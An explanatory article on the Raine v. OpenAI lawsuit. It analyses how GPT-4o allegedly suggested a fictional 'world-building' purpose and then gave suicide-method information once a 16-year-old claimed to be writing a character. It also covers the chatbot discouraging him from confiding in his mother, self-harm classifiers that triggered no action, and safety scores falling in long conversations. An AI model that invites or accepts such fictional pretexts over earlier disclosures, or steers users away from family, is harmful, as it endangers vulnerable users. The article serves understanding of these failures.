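# When a chatbot suggests fiction as a way around its own self-harm safeguards

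## What does the lawsuit say ChatGPT told Adam Raine, and how does OpenAI answer?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death on 26 August 2025. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is before the Superior Court of California in San Francisco. The Raines' son Adam, a California high school student, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025 at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, steered him away from his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

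Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and findahelpline.com lists services in other countries.

Adam used ChatGPT when its replies came from GPT-4o, a trained model that OpenAI released in May 2024. The fullest public account of what it wrote to him is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. The firm chose the excerpts, and OpenAI disputes the impression they give. People who want a chatbot to discuss something it should refuse often present the request as material for a story, a character or an invented world. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested this fictional framing to their son.

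### The safeguards at issue

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. The dispute involves refusals, crisis referrals and classifiers, which work differently and can fail separately.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. Among other things, the model learns from this training, rather than from a list of forbidden questions, to refuse certain requests. It tends to refuse them, but not always. Its reply depends on the wording of the request and the rest of the conversation, so it may grant a request in one form that it refuses in another.

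A crisis referral points the user to a helpline, a professional or a trusted person. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage users to contact a helpline when a message suggests distress or self-harm, according to the New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Adam's father found messages urging him to contact a helpline "again and again" in his son's chats. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the Times that the company deliberately trained the model not to cut users off when they discuss suicide, because users find that jarring. The model was meant to keep talking while directing them to help. A reply can therefore include a crisis referral and still answer the user's question.

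A classifier is a program, separate from the model that writes the replies, that scores messages for risk and can block or flag them. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's classifiers flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. A photograph that Adam sent on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk, though the lawyers regard it as the plainest warning.

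A classifier's score has no effect unless the company attaches an action to it, and the lawyers allege that OpenAI attached none here. They say its systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and had declined to make him an image of a public figure. If the figures are right, the classifiers detected a great deal but triggered no action, so most of this failure lay outside the model.

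### The exchange of 21 March 2025

According to the complaint, Adam had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts before the disputed exchange, starting in December 2024. On 10 March 2025 he asked whether the chatbot would consider him suicidal, and it replied that what he described was suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. The lawyers also quote, without dates, several messages in which he said he meant to die that night. They say ChatGPT responded to each by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

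On 21 March Adam asked a general question about methods, and ChatGPT answered with information about them. The excerpt shows no refusal at this point, and neither Adam nor ChatGPT had yet mentioned fiction.

ChatGPT then wrote that if he was asking from a "writing or world-building angle", he should let it know, and it could help make the material accurate and realistic. It added, "If you're asking for personal reasons, I'm here for that too."

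Adam immediately asked something more specific. ChatGPT at first resisted and provided crisis resources, according to a bracketed note in the complaint, which gives no quotation here. Adam replied that he was building a character. ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave the method information as advice about the character, followed by more detail. The lawyers allege that shortly after four the next morning, he returned and told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt he had made in the way it had described.

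The bracketed note "initially resists" leaves out the model's actual words, which would be the most useful line in the exchange. The phrase could describe a firm refusal or a helpline number with a mild request for clarification. Abandoning a firm refusal after one short sentence would be a serious failure of training. In the second case the fault would be different, since the model would have invited an explanation and accepted the first one it got.

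Edelson PC concludes from the offer that ChatGPT "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols by claiming creative purposes" and understood he was likely asking for personal reasons. In the quoted words, ChatGPT offers help with the writing if he was writing and support if the matter was personal. Neither of the firm's conclusions is stated there. ChatGPT mentions personal reasons as a possibility, and "likely" is the lawyers' addition. It does not mention a rule or a safeguard, or tell him to say anything untrue.

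The order of events supports the lawyers' first conclusion. ChatGPT told Adam what kind of purpose would lead it to help, and its offer even mentioned characters. When it then resisted a question, he stated a purpose of that kind and it helped. The word "taught" doesn't require the program to have intended this, because a user can learn what a system will accept from how it responds.

There are also reasons to doubt that Adam got the idea from ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the offer before it resisted, and after giving an answer that had no fictional purpose, so there was no refusal to get around at that point. Fictional framing is a familiar trick, and a teenager who had spent months with a chatbot might already have known it. The excerpts do not show whether Adam had used it before 21 March. If he had not, the lawyers' reading becomes much more probable. The published lines show that ChatGPT named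 an acceptable purpose and then accepted it after first resisting, but where Adam got the idea has to be inferred.

Press accounts have often missed this difference. A commentary in TribLive, citing the complaint's transcripts, reported as fact that ChatGPT had offered Adam detailed instructions on condition that they were for a "story", though the quoted offer does not promise them. *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), a blog post that reproduces an Ars Technica report, also says the chatbot taught the teenager to subvert its safety features, but attributes this allegation to his parents.

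The lawyers also write that ChatGPT answered on 21 March even though it "had the full history" of Adam's suicidal thoughts. That may be true, but the complaint does not say whether his earlier disclosures were in the same chat. It does describe GPT-4o's memory feature, which, according to OpenAI, saved details that might be useful in later conversations. Those details are less than a full transcript, but the lawyers say they included that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

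Fictional framing accounts for only part of what the parents allege. From January 2025, according to Edelson PC, when Adam asked about a method, ChatGPT usually gave detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources. In the final conversation, on 11 April, ChatGPT told Adam that it knew what he was asking and gave technical answers anyway. The quoted messages contain no story or character, so a safeguard that detected every fictional excuse would not have changed those replies.

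### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, denying that it is liable. Yang (2025) covers the filing in detail for NBC News in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company's lawyers wrote that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows that his death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT".

OpenAI's main factual point is that ChatGPT told Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Carrier Management (2025), in a longer version of a Bloomberg report, quotes the filing as saying that the chatbot directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data supplied by the family's lawyers. The two totals may measure different things, since advice to talk to a relative is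 a referral but not a warning.

Either figure shows that ChatGPT often gave crisis referrals. The parents do not claim otherwise, and their complaint records several. But a count of referrals does not show what came after each one. On 21 March, ChatGPT provided crisis resources in a reply that would presumably count towards OpenAI's total, and the method information followed one message later.

OpenAI also argues that Adam got round the safeguards. The Decoder summarises the company's position as a claim that he disguised his intentions, and OpenAI relies on his statements that his questions were fictional or academic. His parents agree that he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons, as Yang notes, and they give the character as their example. But while OpenAI treats the false purpose as Adam's evasion, his parents say ChatGPT invited him to give one.

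OpenAI makes this evasion part of a broader argument that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its filing attributes the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It cites terms of use that bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent or guardian's consent, prohibit its use for suicide or self-harm, and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Under the same terms, users accept that they rely on the chatbot at their "sole risk".

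The disputed exchange weakens some of OpenAI's defenses more than others. OpenAI will find it hard to call fictional framing unforeseeable if ChatGPT suggested it a message or two earlier. It will have similar trouble relying on its age rule if the memory feature had stored that the user was 16. The ban on use for self-harm doesn't depend on the exchange, but a court may still ask how much such a contract term protects OpenAI when ChatGPT kept answering.

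On causation, OpenAI points to Adam's history before ChatGPT. According to its filing, he told the chatbot that for several years before he used it, he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts. The complaint does not contradict this, and it quotes a message from his last days in which he said his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. This history makes it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it does not settle the legal question of causation, because California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one.

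In its filing, OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". OpenAI says that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the passage. The parents can point to an exchange in late March, when Adam described a difficult talk with his mother and ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" for now to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. If that excerpt is fair, ChatGPT was discouraging the kind of contact its crisis referrals recommended.

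In its defence, OpenAI also says that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. It invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that has largely protected technology platforms from liability for content that appears on them. Yang describes how it applies to AI as uncertain. The difficulty is that OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies, while the statute was developed around material that users post.

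Jay Edelson, the family's lead counsel, called OpenAI's response "disturbing". He said the company ignored the evidence that it had rushed GPT-4o to market, that it had twice changed its Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave) in ways that kept ChatGPT engaged in conversations about self-harm, and that the chatbot had talked Adam out of confiding in his parents. He said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. He also objected that OpenAI, in citing its terms of use, was faulting Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

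The complaint's excerpts don't fully support that last remark. They show that GPT-4o made the offer, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to, or that the model's training made such offers common.

The full chat logs would help with several of these points. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed its answer, OpenAI said that the original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, and that it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, which keeps them from the public. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI said that the Raine family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest.

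### The proceedings since the answer

As of 27 December 2025, none of the cases against OpenAI over suicides had reached trial (The Washington Post, 2025). Seven other California suits had been filed by then, and their plaintiffs asked the courts to coordinate them with *Raine*, which would put all the cases before one judge. They argued that the suits concerned the same product and would meet the same defences. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it.

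Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the petition on 3 February 2026. His order coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and recommended San Francisco as the site. It also stayed all of them until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or further challenges to the pleadings, but they still had to confer in good faith over pending evidence requests. The order makes no finding on what ChatGPT told Adam or why he died.

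At the end of that month, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected the court to assign the judge within days and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. On 18 October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had just filed four more private suits in San Francisco with its co-counsel and expected the suits to join the proceeding.

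## Why would a chatbot offer a way around its own refusal?

A model doesn't need any aim of defeating its safeguards to suggest a fictional purpose. The failure that the Raines allege can develop in four steps:

1. A user asks a question that has both an innocent and a dangerous reading.
2. The model names an innocent purpose for which it would answer.
3. The user states that purpose.
4. The model gives this unverified statement more weight than what the user disclosed earlier, and answers.

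The first two steps can come from ordinary helpfulness. Novelists, screenwriters, students and bereaved relatives write about suicide, and a chatbot that turned them away would fail many people who mean no harm. Asking about purpose is also often good practice. Pharmacists do it, and clinicians learn to ask patients directly whether they are thinking of suicide.

OpenAI also wanted a model that had to decline one kind of help to "suggest other ways it could help" with a permissible goal. This guidance was in OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025, the version in force at the time of the disputed exchange. In the Spec's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines, then offers to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision.

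GPT-4o's offer to Adam resembled this, but while an appeal is a real substitute for a forged signature, realistic method information is the same information whether or not it is for a story. The offer also included help with tone and a character's psychology, which a model can give without any technical detail. If GPT-4o had given only that help after Adam mentioned a character, the offer would have done far less damage.

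A user can state a purpose in one sentence, and the model cannot check whether it is true. OpenAI had noticed this problem with political persuasion. The February text bars political persuasion tailored to an individual, even for users who ask the model to change their own minds. OpenAI explains in a note that people could otherwise pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate, but the rule on self-harm has no such note.

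The last step, accepting the user's claim to be writing fiction, is the hardest to excuse. A model composes each reply from the text it is given. The user's latest statement is explicit and bears directly on the request, while a disclosure may be many messages back or in a different chat. Most people who mention a novel are presumably writing one, so a model that learns to accept the claim will usually be right, but it will be wrong in the cases where the earlier disclosure matters most.

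### What the suggestion does to the evidence

A user's claim to be writing fiction is useful evidence only if people at risk make it less often than writers do. An example with invented numbers shows how the value of that evidence changes when the chatbot is the one to suggest fiction.

Suppose 100 users ask an ambiguous question, and half are writers and half are at risk. If 60% of the writers but only 6% of the users at risk volunteer that the question is for fiction, 30 writers and three users at risk will mention fiction. The chance that a user who mentions it is at risk is then about 9%, compared with 50% for all 100 users.

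Now suppose the chatbot suggests the purpose first, and 90% of writers and 60% of users at risk then state it. Among the same 100 users, that is 45 writers and 30 users at risk. The chance that a user who states the purpose is at risk falls only to 40%.

| Chance of risk before the user states a purpose (invented) | After the user volunteers it | After the chatbot suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 9% | 40% |
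| 90% | about 47% | about 86% |

Suppose a user says a request is for fiction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is at risk are then the earlier odds multiplied by the share of at-risk users who say this and divided by the share of writers who do. The odds fall to a tenth of their earlier value when the user volunteers that purpose, but only to two thirds when the chatbot suggests it first, so the suggestion removes most of the evidence that the user's answer was meant to provide.

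Nobody has published the real percentages, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the ones used here. It holds whenever the suggestion increases claims to be writing fiction by a larger factor among users at risk than among writers. That is likely, because many writers would have mentioned their story anyway.

The row that starts at 90% is closer to Adam's situation, if GPT-4o could draw on what he had told it. Eleven days earlier, ChatGPT had told him that he was describing suicidal ideation. Even if he had volunteered a purpose without ChatGPT suggesting one, the chance that he was at risk would still have been near one half, so it would not have been safe to answer.

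The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, because a writer who is refused loses some technical detail in a scene, while a person at risk who gets an answer may die. Even 9% is therefore arguably too high for method information.

### The rules that the lawyers blame

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, attribute the chatbot's behavior to OpenAI's written rules. They allege that OpenAI dropped a categorical refusal in May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o, and weakened its protections again in February 2025. The documents support part of this account.

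The earliest rules, dating from July 2022, required ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content, as Fortune (2023) reported when they became public the following February. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023) describes them as part of the guidelines for the human reviewers who help fine-tune ChatGPT. The complaint reproduces the passage on self-harm, which covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm and gives "I can't answer that" as its sample refusal.

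The lawyers call this a duty to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", which is broader than the rule's text. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts is not requesting content that promotes or depicts suicide. But a story can depict suicide, so a model that followed the old rule to the letter would have refused to write such a story and had no reason to offer help with one. It would also have refused serious novelists who wanted help depicting suicide. The sample refusal contains no crisis referral.

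According to the lawyers, OpenAI's first Model Spec, of 8 May 2024, replaced these guidelines. They object to its instruction that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. Their quotation ends just before a sentence that refers the reader to the rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. The lawyers acknowledge this rule elsewhere but write that it came only after the instruction to stay in the conversation. In the document, the rule comes first. It also ranks higher, because users cannot override a rule, while the instruction to stay is a default.

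A model can follow both instructions by refusing to discuss methods while continuing to talk about how the person feels, though the lawyers call the two an "unresolvable contradiction". OpenAI's examples of bad replies include one in which the model says it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic, so the instruction to continue the conversation seems meant to stop chatbots from abandoning people in distress. The lawyers have a stronger argument that this instruction ruled out ending a conversation that had become dangerous.

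The first Model Spec placed self-harm under "information hazards", together with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 commentary, objects to this grouping and recommends two separate rules, because one needs to be much more robust to workarounds than the other.

In February 2025, OpenAI did put information hazards and self-harm in separate sections. Information hazards are now under disallowed content, and self-harm is under "Take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers present the move as permission to engage with the subject, and contrast a firm ban on reproducing copyrighted material with an instruction merely to "try" to prevent harm. The new self-harm section does use the word "try", but it also keeps the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, in the same words as before. Its example is a request for suicide methods, with a refusal as the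 correct reply. Neither users nor developers can override the ban.

The move still had a drawback. OpenAI added a warning to the section on disallowed content that an informational or historical purpose does not make restricted material acceptable. The self-harm rule has no such warning, although it makes no exception for fiction either. The ban on detailed steps that "could harm people" arguably covers suicide methods anyway, but OpenAI left readers to infer this in the area where a false purpose may be most dangerous.

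### "Assume best intentions"

According to Edelson PC, the Model Spec also told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users to clarify their intent. If that were right, OpenAI's own rules would have made the safeguard unworkable, because ChatGPT would have had to refuse requests about suicide without being able to find out which requests those were.

The lawyers attribute this conflict to the rushed work before GPT-4o's release, but the May 2024 rules don't fit that account well. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced them, lists "Assume best intentions" directly above "Ask clarifying questions when necessary".

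The prohibition the lawyers describe appears in the February 2025 version, in a rule about illicit behaviour. When a user's intent is unclear "and compliance is not disallowed for other reasons", the model should typically assume the best and comply. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the rule's example, a user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build the bomb.

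On its most natural reading, this rule does not cover suicide methods, because another rule already disallows the answer. The wording leaves some room for the lawyers' view, since the words about asking follow a semicolon and could stand alone. A model trained on the bomb example might also apply the habit to other subjects. But the disputed message invited Adam to state his purpose. If a ban on asking applied, GPT-4o broke it, so the ban can hardly explain the message.

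The "assume best intentions" principle applies only outside the specific restrictions listed elsewhere in the document, which include self-harm. It has the same rank as the ban on enabling self-harm, and when two principles of that rank conflict, the model should "default to inaction". The lawyers also claim that OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocence each time. Under the February text, however, models should consider the user's history where it is available and lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant.

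Another passage under the same heading helps the lawyers more. In it, OpenAI accepted that a model may give information in one framing that it would refuse in another. For example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. OpenAI called this "not ideal" and classed any resulting abuse as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". It later took a similar position in court about Adam. The passage shows that OpenAI knew a change of framing could get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and had decided, in general, to tolerate the risk, though it doesn't permit giving information about self-harm methods for a story.

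OpenAI's next version, of 11 April 2025, kept the same wording on intent, self-harm and mental health. Adam died on the day it appeared.

### Rival explanations

These statements of intent cannot establish why GPT-4o wrote what it did. The first version of the Model Spec included a notice that OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, although parts drew on earlier training documents. GPT-4o came out five days later. According to the February version, OpenAI's released models did not yet fully reflect it.

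In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tests how well models follow the specifications their own developers publish.

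GPT-4o's first answer on 21 March looks like a gap of this kind. Both the 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's written rules use a list of common methods as their example of a wrong reply to someone asking about suicide, and GPT-4o's answer was similar. Adam had asked about people in general, so his question could be read as innocent, unlike the one in OpenAI's example. Even so, the rules are a poor explanation for a reply so close to their own example of a violation.

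The rules may still have shaped the model indirectly. OpenAI intended the first Model Spec as guidance for the researchers and trainers who produce and rate example replies. If they rewarded warmth, charitable readings and offers of further help more consistently than they penalised disclosure of methods, GPT-4o could have learned those habits better than it learned to withhold methods. The lawyers point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February revision, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same rise. They also allege that ChatGPT was already giving him method information in January, which would mean the revision did not start the disclosures.

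A second possibility is that training made GPT-4o too agreeable, regardless of its written rules. People tend to rate accommodating replies highly, so a model trained on such ratings may learn to accept a user's account of himself. This would have gone against the February text, which warns models not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant". As evidence, the lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that at the end of April 2025 about an update it had released after Adam's death and then withdrawn. The admission shows that OpenAI's training could produce this fault, but not that the version Adam used in March had it.

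GPT-4o may also have failed to use what Adam had disclosed. If his earlier messages were in another chat, the model may have had only a few saved details. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, describes research into how to make a model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. OpenAI has since introduced short safety summaries that carry such information into later chats. But missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* describes a 2025 study in which several companies' chatbots let a stated purpose outweigh a disclosure made earlier in the same conversation.

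Missing context also doesn't easily explain the final conversation with Adam because, according to the complaint, ChatGPT referred to a plan he had disclosed before. A model can fail for different reasons at different times, though.

Experiments could separate these explanations. OpenAI is best placed to run them because it has the training records and presumably the older versions of GPT-4o. Investigators could replay the March exchange many times with Adam's disclosures removed, left where they were, or repeated just before the request. If GPT-4o refused only when the disclosure was close by, the main fault would be its use of context. If it answered even then, they would have to look at its training. They could compare versions from before and after training on people's ratings, and check whether the later one also accepted doubtful claims on harmless subjects, which would point to general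 agreeableness. To test the influence of the rules, they would need the instructions given to trainers and the replies those trainers rewarded. If those included offers to treat a question about suicide methods as research for a story, the lawyers would have much better evidence than anything in the Model Spec.

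## Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer?

OpenAI says they can. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement on how ChatGPT handles people in crisis. It conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages might offer an answer that goes against the safeguards.

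OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. It also reported that the classifiers had let some of these replies through, usually because they underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

OpenAI's statement does not say how long a "long conversation" is, how often the safeguards fail, or why. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had known of the flaw for some time and hid it from users and regulators. The phrase "We have learned over time" implies that OpenAI knew of the problem before it published the statement, but does not show whether it knew before Adam died.

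### GPT-4o's test scores

The main figures in this dispute are two scores for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The law firm Edelson PC says the model scored 100% when testers asked one harmful question at a time and 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The firm took the scores from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with that model in August 2025. The same scores appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download.

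OpenAI designed the newer test set to be harder than the older one and said it expected lower scores as a result. Recent models got nearly everything right on the older set, so OpenAI built the replacement from conversations closer to real use, which it described as "highly multi-turn and less straightforward". The fall from 100% to 73.5% therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

In both sets, another language model graded the replies, and a reply passed if it contained nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy. A reply could apparently pass without a crisis referral.

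| Model | Older tests, self-harm | Harder multi-turn tests, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Comparing the models is more informative than comparing the tests, because all three models faced the same hard conversations. GPT-4o failed 26.5% of the time, while two other OpenAI models available that summer failed 9% to 10% of the time. GPT-4o and o4-mini both had perfect scores on the older tests, so those tests didn't reveal the gap between them. This supports the lawyers' practical complaint about single-question testing, even though the scores don't isolate the effect of length.

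The harder set may exaggerate GPT-4o's weakness relative to the other models. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and many of those cases may have come from GPT-4o's failures. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested may also differ from the one Adam used in March.

### More replies or worse replies

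A long conversation can contain an unsafe reply even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose each reply to a risky message has a 1% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten replies and about 98% for 377, the number of messages in Adam's chats that OpenAI's classifiers flagged, according to the complaint.

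If safeguards degrade as a conversation grows longer, the 1% failure rate itself rises. OpenAI's example of a hotline number followed much later by a harmful answer fits either this account or a small risk that is present from the first message. To tell them apart, testers would have to make the same request early and late in otherwise similar conversations and compare the failure rates. The difference affects the remedy, since better training on long conversations would do little about a risk that is present from the start.

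### Why longer conversations might be harder

The simplest explanation is that models learn to refuse mostly from examples only a message or two long, so they get little training in refusing after 200 messages. OpenAI did not describe the length of its training examples in its statement, so this remains a guess. There is better evidence of a gap in testing, because models that got perfect scores on the older tests later performed very differently.

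A model also writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once it has given a harmful answer, the text it is continuing contains a precedent for another. OpenAI seems to have designed its hard tests with this in mind. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". This makes them a good test of recovery from earlier mistakes. But nobody can separate the effect of length from that of bad precedent unless there are results for the same conversations without the planted replies.

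Across Adam's chats, Edelson PC counted 213 mentions of suicide by him and 1,275 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's higher count is less damning than it looks, since it presumably includes crisis referrals and ChatGPT's messages tend to be longer than a user's.

Memory across chats could help or harm. Edelson PC's lawyers say that ChatGPT's memory was on by default, that Adam left it on, and that it let GPT-4o tailor its replies to his personality and deepen his attachment. The same feature could have given the model, in a new chat, the information that he was 16 and in danger. Without that information, a model can fail at the first message, before the conversation has had time to weaken its safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its models gave more safe replies in tests after it provided notes on earlier chats and trained them to use such context, which is evidence that missing context matters.

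The evidence that GPT-4o grew more agreeable as a conversation went on is weaker. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission, about the withdrawn April 2025 update, that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". This suggests that OpenAI had paid too much attention to whether a single reply pleased people, but it doesn't establish that agreeableness increased within a conversation.

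### Scoring messages and judging conversations

A classifier that scores each message separately can miss what is clear from the whole conversation. According to Edelson PC's figures, a system that acted only on scores above 90% would not have acted on 94% of the messages flagged in Adam's chats.

The lawyers present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But for the final photograph they cite the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers. The lawyers may have run the material through it after Adam's death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect rather than what the company saw.

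A single classifier score is weak grounds for ending a conversation, because most flagged messages may be harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 495 of the 500 real cases and 9,995 harmless messages, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct.

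Repeated flags on one account, like those on Adam's, are much stronger evidence than a single flag. But counting flags isn't enough, because a novelist writing a book about suicide would also trigger them week after week. To tell the novelist from a user at risk, a system has to use the content and order of the messages. A request for material about a character means something different when it comes from a user who described his own suicidal thoughts 11 days earlier.

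Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations in this way. In August 2025, OpenAI described a team of people who reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, but it described no equivalent for self-harm.

The 0% score for the photograph from Adam's last night is a separate failure. The lawyers point to the months of messages before it, but from their description, a classifier should have recognised the danger from the image alone. OpenAI's plan to adjust its thresholds would not have helped, because no threshold above zero would have flagged a score of zero. A check on the whole conversation would at least have given the system another chance to detect the danger.

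### Newer models

OpenAI published its first results for long conversations on 27 October 2025. It estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in a set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. It also said that, in a test with requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, the safety of the GPT-5 version released on 3 October "holds up better over long conversations". That comes closer to measuring degradation than GPT-4o's two scores do, since it concerns how safety changes with length, and it implies that an earlier model had deteriorated more.

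The same model scored lower on the hard tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model gave no disallowed content in 89% of the test cases involving self-harm instructions, up from 80.5% for the August version. Results can differ this much because the tests use different conversations, so the 95% figure is not a general safety rate.

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate 630 replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. But across OpenAI's mental-health reviews, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A score above 95% from OpenAI therefore means that replies nearly always met the company's standard, which some clinicians might dispute in a given case.

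In most of these tests, the model wrote only the next reply to a conversation that testers had prepared. In March 2026, OpenAI added simulated users that respond to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that these users are realistic but adversarial, and that the score is the share of all the model's replies, not just the last, that comply with policy. On self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 84.5%, GPT-5.2 Instant 92.0% and GPT-5.3 Instant 91.1%.

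The newest of the three did slightly worse than its predecessor, and its score on the fixed conversations was also lower, at 89.5% compared with 92.3%. OpenAI said it saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies when it tried the model with real users. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that a different model did better than all earlier ones on the simulated conversations.

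With a score of 91.1% per reply, ten replies would have about a 61% chance of including at least one that broke policy, if lapses were independent. Ordinary users are much less likely than these simulated ones to provoke a lapse, so this isn't an estimate of real risk. The score averages early and late replies, which hides any decline between them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that becomes clear only over time. The company had updated its training so that models would take earlier warning signs into account when interpreting a later request. For danger spread over several chats, it added safety summaries. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety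 concern. They are separate from the memory feature that personalises replies.

In OpenAI's own tests, which measured how often a model gave the intended safe reply, performance on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

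The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a summary that wrongly described a user's own crisis as research for a novel would carry that mistake into every chat that relied on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported significant gains on test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tested the model both alone and with safety context from other conversations. These tests resemble Adam's situation much more closely than a list of single harmful questions does. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still includes mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users.

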